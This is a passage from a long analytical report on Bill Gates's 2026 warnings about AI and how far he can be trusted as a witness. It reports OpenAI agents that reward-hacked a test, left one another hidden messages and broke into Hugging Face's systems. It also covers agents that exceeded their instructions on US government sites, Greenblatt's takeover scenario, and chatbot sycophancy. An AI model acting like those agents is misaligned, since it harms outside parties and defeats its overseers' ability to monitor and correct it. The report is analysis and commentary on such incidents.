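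The only source Gates gave GeekWire was the podcast episode with Ryan Greenblatt. But he had also been thinking about how labs train their models. In *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"*, a law firm's podcast, Forrest and Caravello described his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said that AI may be difficult to steer reliably and connected this with reward hacking.

In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model scores well without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking, and training then makes that behaviour more likely too. On *Decoder*, Gates argued that a model may break any rule the developer forgot to include in the score, even by deceiving people or leaving a closed test environment. He called this a failure of alignment and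 said it did not mean the model had become conscious.

### What did OpenAI disclose?

On 21 July, a month before Gates's essay, OpenAI (2026) reported a case of this that it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Several of its models had broken out of a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

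OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August, the same day as Gates's essay. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to leave one another messages. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably off limits, but carried on.

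They gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI had missed chances to stop this. The agents began leaving messages in May, and one internal team noticed some of the activity late that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. Their repairs erased the messages, and within days the agents found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

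Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt, the expert Gates cited on loss of control, helped lead the analysis, which covered the clearest example of such a loss.

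OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release. By 18 August it had paused some training of its frontier models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), and was moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training again in late September after finding that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that those agents apparently exposed no private information. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test.

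For more than two months, OpenAI's agents acted against the company's intentions, and its first attempt to correct them failed. That was a loss of control, but a limited one, because OpenAI could still switch the model off once it understood what was happening, and the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power.

### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt worries about what happens when such models become much more capable. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he began with AI research. Models can practise much of this work on small problems with clear scores, so he expects them to become very good at it. He thinks they could fully automate it by about 2030 or 2031. Each generation would then help build the next, and the field might make four or five years' progress in a single year.

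Safety would not automatically keep up, because a new model's honesty is much harder to check than its speed or accuracy. Greenblatt expects models to build more and more of the training for their successors, until the people in charge no longer understand what that training rewards.

Even if developers punish the cheating they catch, training still rewards the rest. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a result that looks right, loses 1 point if the developer catches it cheating, and gets nothing for an honest failure. If the developer catches a share *d* of the cheats, and the rest all look right, cheating earns an average of (1 − *d*) − *d*, or 1 − 2*d*, points. On a task the model can solve honestly one time in ten, honest work earns an average of 0.1 points, so cheating scores higher unless the developer catches at least 45 per cent of it. On a task the model can solve honestly 95 times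 in 100, cheating scores higher only if the developer catches less than 2.5 per cent of it.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Greenblatt sees the worst behaviour when he pushes models to the limit of their abilities. OpenAI found the same pattern in July. Its hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Giving a model some credit for admitting it is stuck would make cheating less attractive.

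From there, Greenblatt imagines models that pursue high scores in almost any situation and have learned to hide how they get them. Seizing control of the company that scores them might eventually be easier than doing the work. They might also pass on their aims to the next generation of models. He put the chance of some kind of AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40 per cent.

Patel objected that parents punish children for misbehaving, and most children learn to behave rather than wait for a chance to rob their parents. Greenblatt replied that children have inherited social instincts and go through far less training of this kind. Patel also pointed out that models had mostly been behaving better in Anthropic's safety tests, even as the labs used more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt accepted this as good news, but suspected that the models often recognised the tests. He had expected bad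 behaviour to become rarer but more extreme, and thought recent events roughly matched this, apart from a rise in misbehaviour he hadn't predicted.

Patel's best objection was that disasters would come first. He argued that an AI that killed a thousand people to raise quarterly profits would surely make governments act. Greenblatt thought they might respond well, but could also imagine the United States and China carrying on because neither wanted to fall behind. By the end, Patel accepted that reward hacking could become extremely destructive, but still didn't think a takeover was very likely.

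Greenblatt called many of the arguments hard to judge and thought that careful, unglamorous work might be enough to prevent a takeover. He expected the situation to become really alarming in about three years. If Gates meant that the loss of control Greenblatt fears had already begun, he was going further than his source.

Gates's later remarks suggest that he did not mean this. In September he called misuse by bad actors the "imminent risk" and ranked it above the longer-term danger of AI slipping out of human control. He also said that AI could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. In December he said he saw no imminent risk of AI taking off by itself. These statements fit what he told GeekWire if he thinks models already disobey in small ways and might disobey in large ones sooner than he used to expect. But anyone who read only the August interview would probably think he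 worries more about a takeover than he does.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House settled the details of President Trump's voluntary testing scheme in early August. About three weeks later, Gates called it empty because it had no threshold for danger and no consequence for crossing one. If testers decided that a model could help someone start a pandemic, the scheme would not stop the company from releasing it. Gates warned that if this didn't change, people would look back on the summer of 2026 as an "eye-of-the-storm type moment."

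Trump defends light regulation by pointing to China. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September, adding that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agrees with much of Gates's diagnosis but shares some of the concern about competition. He told Hutchinson that America should get its existing agencies to adopt the right policies and does not need new agencies.

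Klein told Gates that the governing view in Washington is that self-interest and the threat of lawsuits are enough to keep companies careful, which is much like Nadella's argument about the courts. Gates replied that makers of drugs, aircraft and cars have to meet safety rules as well as face lawsuits. On *Decoder* he added that after an attack with an unguarded open-weight model, people might not know whom to sue. The threat of a lawsuit is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for damage much larger than everything it owns.

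The practical case for starting with voluntary tests is stronger. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these dangers well, and a legal threshold based on a poor test could block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Companies may also share more with testers who can't punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, though no law required it.

But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company. It never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so a pre-release test, voluntary or compulsory, would not have covered it. A rule that dealt with loss of control would have to apply while companies are still training and testing their models. Gates's proposal for molecules is mainly about how people use models, so it wouldn't cover training and testing either.

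### Has AI crossed the thresholds?

| Threshold | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Partly crossed | Labs can't rule out serious help, but no public study shows that AI makes a mass-casualty weapon achievable |
| Cyberattacks | Crossed | Attackers have used AI against real organisations, and AI agents have broken into one unprompted |
| Emotional dependence | Partly crossed | Some users are dependent, but it is unclear how far AI caused this |
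| Large job losses | Disputed | Young workers in exposed jobs seem to be losing out, while national figures barely move |
| Loss of control | Partly crossed | Agents escaped their developer's control for weeks, but people could still shut them down |

Gates's phrase "in the process of crossing" fairly describes four of the five dangers, and may turn out to be right about jobs. His claim that AI can already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions of people is much less well supported. He could be right, since the labs test for this privately and don't publish everything they find, but he has not said what convinced him.

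## How does Gates use AI himself?

Although Gates warns about AI, he finds it enthralling and, at 70, uses it more than most people half his age, according to GeekWire's podcast notes.

Gates has long been known for emailing colleagues late at night, about the programming language Java in his Microsoft days and about malaria more recently. He now sends many of those questions to chatbots. He joked that he used to email "Claude-like people," but they were slow and didn't know about some of the topics. "Now, there's no reason to go to sleep," he told GeekWire, giving the example of wanting to understand sodium batteries, a cheaper alternative to lithium ones, at three in the morning.

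Gates also uses AI "to better understand my own health," as he wrote in his January 2026 letter, which GeekWire summarised. This use is riskier. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever method they preferred. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases on their own. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the people without them, partly because they left out details the models needed. Today's models are better, though, and Gates has spent decades around medical research and can easily check with a doctor.

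He has also used Claude to work on policy, including his idea of keeping 40 per cent of work for people through shorter days and earlier retirement. These changes would divide the remaining work among more people without creating any more of it. The following calculation is not his, but it shows how drastic the changes would be. If people now work 40 hours a week from the age of 20 to 65, and machines take over 60 per cent of those hours, the working week would have to fall to 16 hours for everyone to have a job. If people also retired at 55, it could be about 20 and a half hours, because each person would work for 35 years instead of 45.

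### The three-way exchange

Claude and ChatGPT belong to rival companies, so Gates carries text between them himself. From what he told GeekWire, an exchange about malaria would go roughly like this:

1. Gates puts a question to Claude and gets an answer.
2. He pastes the question and Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asks for its assessment.
3. He adds his own view, which might be a doubt, a further question or something he knows from the Gates Foundation's work.
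4. He takes ChatGPT's reply and his own comment back to Claude, and the argument continues.
5. He pastes the whole conversation into a message to colleagues.

Gates described the resulting text as "me, Claude, me, ChatGPT" and called the recipients "my poor humans that I work with". He named malaria and nutrition as subjects he handles this way. The specialists who receive these conversations are probably his best protection against errors, if they have time to read them.

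His published remarks don't show whether he ever asks Claude and ChatGPT separately before showing one the other's answer. Their agreement is more reliable if he does. Suppose each model gets 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and they make their mistakes independently. Both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they will be right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94 per cent. But suppose ChatGPT sees Claude's answer first and goes along with it in half the cases where it would have disagreed. They will then agree in 84 cases out of 100, but only 72 of those answers will be right, or 86 per cent.

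Real models' mistakes aren't independent either. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

### Does debate between models improve accuracy?

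Early results were promising. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Accuracy on arithmetic was 82 per cent, up from 67 per cent for a single copy, and accuracy on school maths problems was 85 per cent, up from 77.

Later researchers doubted that debate caused the improvement. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li compared full debates with a vote that took the models' most common answer before any discussion. On seven benchmarks, the vote alone accounted for most of the improvement. They also proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of debate, discussion doesn't change the average chance of a correct answer from one round to the next, because switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out on average.

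In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The debates used more computing but often did no better than a single model that reasoned step by step, or one that answered several times and used its most common answer. Mixing different models helped, which is encouraging for Gates. But Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that even mixed groups could become less accurate as they debated, because models gave up correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning.

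Most of these tests used models far weaker than the ones Gates has now, on questions with known answers. They also let the models decide, whereas Gates reads the argument and decides for himself.

Two other experiments resemble his practice more closely. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. A year later, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard only one.

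In both experiments, the researchers assigned each model a side. Claude and ChatGPT are free to agree with each other, so Gates would probably learn more if he told one of them to argue against the other's answer.

### Do chatbots agree with their users too readily?

They often do, and researchers call this sycophancy. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured it in *SycEval* (2025) by asking versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini questions about maths and medicine, then arguing against whatever answer they gave. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. They switched from wrong to right in about 44 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in nearly 15 per cent.

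In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared personal advice from 11 leading models with advice from humans. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model left participants surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. Participants still trusted the flattering models more, which gives companies that rely on users' ratings a reason not to fix the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too flattering.

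If Gates tells both chatbots what he thinks before they answer, each may shift towards his view, and he could mistake their agreement for two independent opinions. His colleagues can catch a factual mistake about malaria, but undue encouragement for an idea like reserving 40 per cent of work is harder to catch, because nobody has tried it and there is no right answer to check against.

Gates later said that AI had also gone from being a joke to taking part in strategy meetings at the Gates Foundation. The stakes there are much higher than in a chat about batteries. *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over about 19 years. AI could be useful in those meetings because staff may hesitate to tell Gates he is wrong. A chatbot could raise objections without risking a job, but someone would have to ask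 it to.

### What shocked him about ChatGPT and Claude Code?

Gates had been waiting for something like this since he was a student. When he left Harvard in 1975, he told Paul Allen, his Microsoft co-founder, that he might regret it if a breakthrough in AI came while they were busy selling simple software. He told Ezra Klein this story in September, in the interview that InoSMI published in Russian translation. Klein also played him a 1995 clip of Gates telling the talk-show host David Letterman that there had been almost no progress towards computers that think.

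On his visits to OpenAI, Gates set its staff a test. He would accept that their system could read, meaning store knowledge in a form it could use, if it could read a biology textbook and get the top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for university credit. OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever then brought the system to his house. It got the top mark and also answered questions that Gates had made up, which it could not have prepared for.

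Gates wrote in "The Age of AI Has Begun", a March 2023 essay, that this demonstration took place in September 2022 and that the system answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. He had expected the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years, but it took a few months. The system was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with a weaker model, so the system that stunned Gates was better than the one the public first saw.

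Gates was surprised partly by how language models learn. They learn mainly by predicting the next token in vast amounts of text, and nobody writes the rules of biology into them. He told GeekWire he had not expected that "a statistical machine would essentially learn to read".

Claude Code shocked Gates for a more personal reason. He told Klein that programming is by far his strongest skill, and that he was obsessed with learning to do it well from the age of 13 to 24. He told The New York Times that AI tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Times dated his close look at Claude Code to 2026, but he told Klein that Claude had caught up with him at the end of 2025. Both could be right if he noticed the improvement late that year and examined it properly a few weeks later.

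Gates has written little commercial software since the early 1980s, so a program could beat him at coding without beating the best programmers of 2026. But he also told GeekWire that "the code is better than human code". Anthropic's models write much of the company's software, which gives this broader claim some support.

### What does he expect from personal agents?

A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for one person in all of their affairs. Gates told GeekWire that such agents mainly lack lasting memory. A human assistant knows whom you trust, whom you avoid and how you like to spend your time, and AI does not yet have that kind of knowledge about people. Chatbots can already save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Gates wants memory that also works across settings, so that an agent planning a trip could take into account a medical appointment or a family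 quarrel.

He thinks separate apps will then matter much less. Instead of opening one program for email and another for travel, he said, "you'll just go to your personal agent." He also said that "we will get to a point where you won't buy things yourself," because an agent can consider far more options than a person has patience for.

Gates made the same forecast in November 2023, when he wrote that within five years (by late 2028) people would no longer need different apps for different tasks. The remarks GeekWire printed in 2026 include no deadline.

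AI agents may not shop more thoroughly than people. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which AI agents ordered meals and hired builders from other AI agents. The buyers tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Better models may compare offers more carefully, but a company that supplies the agent and also takes a commission from shops would still have a reason to steer its users.

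An agent with such a memory would also hold more information about its user than most friends do. That could make the AI companions Gates worries about even more attractive to children.

### How can "heaven" be a net negative?

Gates told GeekWire that "from a productivity point of view, we are in heaven," but also that if people don't step up, "the negatives will substantially outweigh the positives." This was a big change from January, when he called himself a lifelong optimist in *The Year Ahead* (Gates, 2026), subtitled "Optimism with Footnotes". By August he found it "very unnatural" to think that innovation might do more harm than good, and he became more worried as he wrote.

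The two remarks are consistent because the first is about how AI affects the person using it and the second is about how it affects everyone. Suppose 100 people can each gain 10 points by using AI, but each person's use takes 15 points from the group, shared equally. Each person gains 10 points and loses only 0.15 from their own use, so all 100 use it. Each then gains 10 points and loses 15 in total, so they would all be better off if nobody used AI, even though each can honestly call it wonderful.

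Gates's questions about batteries presumably harm nobody. But criminals can use the same models, and revenue from satisfied customers helps fund more powerful models.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. Gates has no job to lose, and he gets more out of a tireless AI expert than a less curious person would. In his essay, he contrasts the benefits with what happens to an accounting worker replaced by a bot, or to someone on $20 an hour whose employer switches to a robot at half the cost. He expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and he expects job losses to hit rich countries first.

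He also made his warning conditional, telling GeekWire that innovation may be a net negative "if it's not managed properly", so good policy could preserve the benefits and reduce the harms. He was gloomier with the Times, saying he didn't like telling people innovation may be a net negative, "But that's where we are."

Gates's word "heaven" is a less reliable measure of how much AI helps him. Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in early 2025, with AI allowed on a random half. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, and Gates is probably right that he learns faster with AI. Still, the experiment shows that people can easily mistake a pleasant way of working for a productive one.

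### The study on critical thinking

Gates's essay includes a warning that could apply to his own AI use. Walsh reports that Gates cited a 2025 study linking heavier AI use to less critical thinking, particularly among younger people. Gates called this "the worst possible time" to lose those skills, because people need them to recognise deepfakes and misinformation. He described the study as preliminary, and Farrington (2026) reports in *Bill Gates Says Heavy AI Use Could Cause Students To End Up Learning Less* that it was a single survey.

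The study is most likely Gerlich (2025), *AI Tools in Society*, which matches on the year, the main finding and the age difference. Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media, surveyed them, and interviewed 50 of them. His 23 survey questions covered how often people used AI, how much they relied on devices to remember things and solve problems, and how they thought critically. People who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores. Gerlich attributes much of this to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool.

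A survey taken at one moment can't establish that using AI lowers critical thinking scores. People who dislike hard thinking may be more inclined to use AI. Age could also explain part of the link, since the younger participants used AI more and scored lower. Gerlich's summary reports this age difference but doesn't show that AI does more damage to the young.

The sample was also unusual, since nearly half the participants had doctorates. The study measured critical thinking partly through self-report, and people who think carefully may judge themselves more harshly.

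The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and another gives −0.68. Squaring these gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which would be 24 per cent or 46 per cent. One of Gerlich's statistical models accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in scores, but only about 12 per cent when he tested it on people whose data he hadn't used to fit it. The journal published a correction in September 2025.

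Other surveys have found similar results. Microsoft researchers found that the more confidence workers had in generative AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing, according to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025). That study doesn't establish cause and effect either.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), is much better evidence. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower, and those who had used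 the tutor scored about the same.

This fits what Gates writes about schools, where he wants an AI tutor that explains a new idea fully at first, then "holds the answer back" when checking whether the pupil has understood. His own exchanges with Claude and ChatGPT may still require some thinking from him, since he has to follow the argument well enough to join in. Someone who pastes a question into one chatbot and accepts the reply gets much less practice.

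## How far can Gates be relied on as a witness?

Gates is credible when he says some AI leaders have told him they are worried. He is less reliable on how many are worried and how deeply, and his account of whether they say so in public changed within two months.

Readers can compare Gates's opinion that AI is dangerous with experiments and incidents. For his claim about AI leaders' private fears, they depend on what he heard, how well he understood it and how fairly he repeats it.

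### What was he in a position to hear?

Few people outside the AI labs have better access to their leaders. Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Gates had conferred extensively with leading AI executives (including Amodei), researchers and safety advocates while preparing his case for stricter rules. "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can," Gates told someone he consulted. He had also been working with OpenAI for a decade, so he knew some of these people before they were famous.

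Gates can also follow the technical side of what AI leaders tell him. If a chief executive says that a model might escape its developers' control, Gates knows enough to ask which model and how. This makes it less likely that he has mistaken a vague remark for a serious one. His technical knowledge doesn't help him much in judging whether the executive is really frightened.

The main weakness of Gates's evidence is that it is second-hand. American courts usually don't accept a witness's account of what someone said outside court as proof that it is true, since nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. They make an exception for people's descriptions of their own feelings at the time, so "she told me she was worried" might be admissible. But the lawyers would ask who she was, when she said it and what words she used. In his August interviews, Gates didn't attribute a private admission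 of fear to any named person.

The conversations weren't neutral either, because Gates was gathering support for a cause. Olson's anonymous sources say he was dismayed by AI's growing abilities, several security incidents and weak regulation. People tend to agree with a host who is obviously worried, particularly when he is famous and his foundation gives away billions of dollars a year.

As a made-up example, suppose only 10 of 20 AI leaders are worried. Eight of them talk to Gates because they want his help, but only two of the other ten do. If one of those two says out of politeness that he is concerned too, Gates hears worry from nine of the ten leaders he talks to, although only half of all the leaders are worried.

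If Gates really knows "basically everybody", the leaders he hears from are less likely to be unrepresentative. But polite agreement would still mislead him. If he spoke to all 20 leaders and half of the 10 unworried ones agreed with him out of courtesy, 15 would sound worried when only 10 were.

Some leaders may instead have played down their fears to Gates. He co-founded Microsoft, which invests in AI labs and competes with them, and a lab chief trying to raise money might not want the company to hear how worried he is. Gates's account could therefore overstate or understate their fears, though leaders seem more likely to have exaggerated to agree with a worried host.

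### How did his own view change?

In July 2023 Gates published an essay titled "The risks of AI are real but manageable." *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) recalls that he compared the disruption with the arrival of the personal computer and the internet, and expected society to adapt. He had opposed a pause in AI development that spring. Yet he had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, along with several of the leaders he now describes as worried. So he must have known about their fears in 2023, at least in outline, and those fears hadn't persuaded him that the risks were unmanageable.

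By early 2025 Gates expected far more from AI. In February he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that within a decade people wouldn't be needed "for most things". Soon afterwards he told the Harvard professor Arthur Brooks that the speed of progress was "a little bit scary" and that there was "no upper bound". He still talked mostly about free medical advice and tutoring.

In his January 2026 letter, whose subtitle includes "Optimism with Footnotes," Gates warned that AI in the wrong hands could lead to something like the COVID pandemic (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). He stressed the same danger in August, but his estimate of the balance between good and harm had changed.

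He explained that change partly as a matter of timing. "The good stuff is moving a bit slowly," he told Axios' *AI+* (2026), whereas apart from robots "the bad stuff is imminent". This claim is more limited than "net negative" suggests, because a person could believe it and still expect AI to do more good than harm by 2045.

His language became stronger in September. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quoted him as saying, "There's never been a weapon as powerful." But on the podcast *Decoder* in October he denied being a doomsayer, according to 虎嗅网's abridged Chinese translation. In November he told CBS's podcast that human extinction was not an immediate risk with present technology, according to 钛媒体's Chinese version.

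He was still mixing alarm with enthusiasm at an Axios event in San Francisco on 3 December. He would be "stunned", Bragg reported, if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyberattack in the news. He dismissed the idea of an "off switch" because he expects AI to guard power grids and financial systems, so turning it off could cut the electricity to hospitals. He also praised AI for helping people with paperwork and government benefits.

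Gates's reversal is good evidence that he is sincere. It required him to say that he had been too relaxed in public three years earlier, and he has spent most of his life promoting computers. He also seldom predicts catastrophe, which makes his warning more informative than the same warning from someone who often does. In October 2025, for example, he published a memo arguing that climate change would not lead to "humanity's demise", which annoyed many people who had campaigned alongside him.

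Gates's interviews are much weaker evidence of other people's fears than of his own. People who have just changed their minds are often quick to interpret what others say as agreement. His alarm also isn't independent of the AI leaders' alarm, because Olson's sources say that talking to the leaders helped convince him how important the problem was. Anyone who counts the leaders' private fears as one reason to worry and Gates's change of mind as another is partly counting the same fears twice.

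Gates gives more weight to the technology. When *Decoder*'s host asked whether incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had prompted him to speak out, he said the underlying reason was that models had become more capable in general. The technology and his friends may both have changed his mind, as few people could say exactly how much of such a change came from their friends.

### Did he repeat the private-fear claim?

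He repeated the part about worry and made it stronger. He largely dropped the part about silence.

An NPR headline in mid-September had already described AI executives as worrying in public. When Gates spoke to Ezra Klein later that month, the argument Constantin reported was about what models can do and why the industry can't regulate itself, and it didn't depend on anyone's private confession.

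On *Decoder*, Gates went well beyond what he had said in August. In the Chinese translation, he said that everyone closest to the core technology, without exception, was very worried about misuse, jobs and human relationships. He also said that technical experts in the industry had been giving clear warnings all along, and it was very rare for insiders to be so frank. Two months earlier, however, he had told Semafor that he found the silence deafening.

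On the CBS podcast, Gates moved further from his original complaint. He named Musk, Altman and Amodei, who disagree about a great deal, and said that all three were giving the same warning. He considered that a clear enough signal. His frustration was now with people who suspected the three men's motives.

| Interview | Who is worried | Who is failing to act or speak |
|---|---|---|
| GeekWire and The New York Times, August | The leaders he knows, and people who understand the technology | The leaders, who mostly keep quiet |
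| *Decoder*, October | Everyone closest to the core technology | Outsiders who think the warnings are exaggerated |
| CBS podcast, November | Musk, Altman and Amodei, among others | Politicians, and people who doubt the warnings are sincere |

At the December event he again complained about the public. Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* quotes him as saying, "I'm just stunned at the lack of societal awareness."

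Events explain some of this. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI twice paused training, and the host of the CBS podcast pointed out that AI companies were now speaking up. Gates would have been a less reliable witness if he had still been complaining of their silence in November.

But events can't explain why he said in October that insiders had been warning people all along. Gates may have meant engineers and researchers when he spoke on *Decoder*, and executives in August. The translation does refer to technical experts and front-line developers. If so, the two statements are compatible, but the engineers' and researchers' fears were never private. He may also have been exaggerating in August because he was angry, and he does sound angry in that week's interviews.

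"Without exception" is also an exaggeration, unless Gates defines worry very broadly. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for research that underlies modern AI, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He might agree with parts of Gates's list on *Decoder*, which was about misuse, jobs and relationships. But if Gates's claim is broad enough to include both LeCun and Amodei, readers can't infer much from it about how frightened anyone is.

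The November remark is also the best evidence yet of what Gates meant by "everybody but Elon". He would hardly cite Musk as someone sincerely sounding the alarm if he believed Musk was the one leader who wasn't worried. The remark fits the reading that Gates doesn't know Musk well enough to report his private thoughts, since Musk's warnings are public. Gates could have changed his mind about Musk between August and November, but he hasn't said so.

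*Decoder*'s host also asked Gates about a version of the claim that labs would like to stop but competition won't let them. Gates said he hadn't heard any company say it wanted to stop completely, and that the discussions he knew of were about controlling the pace and bringing in government reviews. This is consistent with what he told GeekWire about slowing down if everybody else did, but more precise. Quoting the August remark as evidence that AI leaders secretly want to halt AI goes further than Gates does.

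### Does he have money at stake?

According to a reprint in The Nightly, an Australian news site, Gates told The New York Times that he was in an unusual position because he understands the industry from the inside but no longer has the profit motive of someone running a company. He still has investments. He owned a little over 1 per cent of Microsoft shortly before he left its board in 2020. The trust that manages the Gates Foundation's endowment sold about two-thirds of its Microsoft shares in the third quarter of 2025, leaving it with about nine million, then worth nearly $5 billion.

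He has said that nearly all the proceeds will go to charity. In May 2025 he pledged 99 per cent of his remaining fortune to the foundation, which is to spend it all and close in 2045. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In His Own Words* (2025) reports him saying that there is "a little bit more that goes to the kids", and some for himself. If he keeps the pledge, his family will keep about $10 million of any extra $1 billion he earns from an investment, which would make no difference to how he lives.

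Gates might care more about the foundation's stake in Microsoft. But a 10 per cent fall in Microsoft's share price would have cost its trust about $500 million on the shares it held in late 2025, or 0.25 per cent of the $200 billion the foundation expects to spend.

Most of these interests should make him more favourable to AI. His warnings and the taxes he proposes could hurt Microsoft's shares. TerraPower, the nuclear company he founded, agreed in January 2026 to develop up to eight reactors for Meta, which wants the electricity for data centres. That month the Gates Foundation and OpenAI also announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to clinics in Africa. In September Gates announced a coalition for global access to AI, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*.

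So money doesn't give Gates a reason to invent or exaggerate other people's fears, though it could explain some of the policies he favors. A rule that open-weight models run only on approved platforms would benefit companies that sell access to closed models or rent out computing, and Microsoft does both. There is no evidence that this motivates him, and someone with no shares in such companies could reach the same view because of the dangers of unmonitored models.

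### What does the antitrust case say about his candour?

Gates conceded to the Times that his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. The Microsoft antitrust case is more specifically relevant because he was a notoriously bad witness in it.

In August 1998 the government's lawyer, David Boies, questioned Gates on video and asked which rival web browsers he had been concerned about in January 1996. Gates replied that he didn't know what Boies meant by "concerned". When Boies asked what he didn't understand about the word, Gates said, "I'm not sure what you mean by it." In 2026 Gates told Axios that he didn't really know anybody who wasn't concerned about AI, and Axios didn't define "concerned" when it published the remark.

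The 1998 video shows that Gates can be evasive when his company is in danger. Microsoft was fighting the government, and he was defending his life's work. He didn't have that motive in 2026, when nobody was suing him over AI and his claims about its leaders embarrassed companies he has helped and invested in.

A more recent exchange is harder to dismiss because it concerns Gates's memory. The host of the CBS podcast said that Gates had opposed government regulation when he ran Microsoft. Gates denied ever saying such a thing. The host then quoted Gates telling the Seattle Post-Intelligencer that there was no need for regulation. Gates didn't dispute the quotation. He answered that AI was completely different from the software of that time, and that nobody blames a word processor when a criminal uses it to write a ransom note.

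That distinction is sensible, but he had flatly denied something he had apparently said himself, and his claim about private fears depends entirely on his memory of what others said. In his defence, the remark about regulation was decades old, while the conversations with AI leaders were recent. People also remember the gist of a conversation better than its wording, which is a reason to trust his report that the leaders are worried more than any exact words he attributes to them.

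### Does the Epstein affair damage his credibility?

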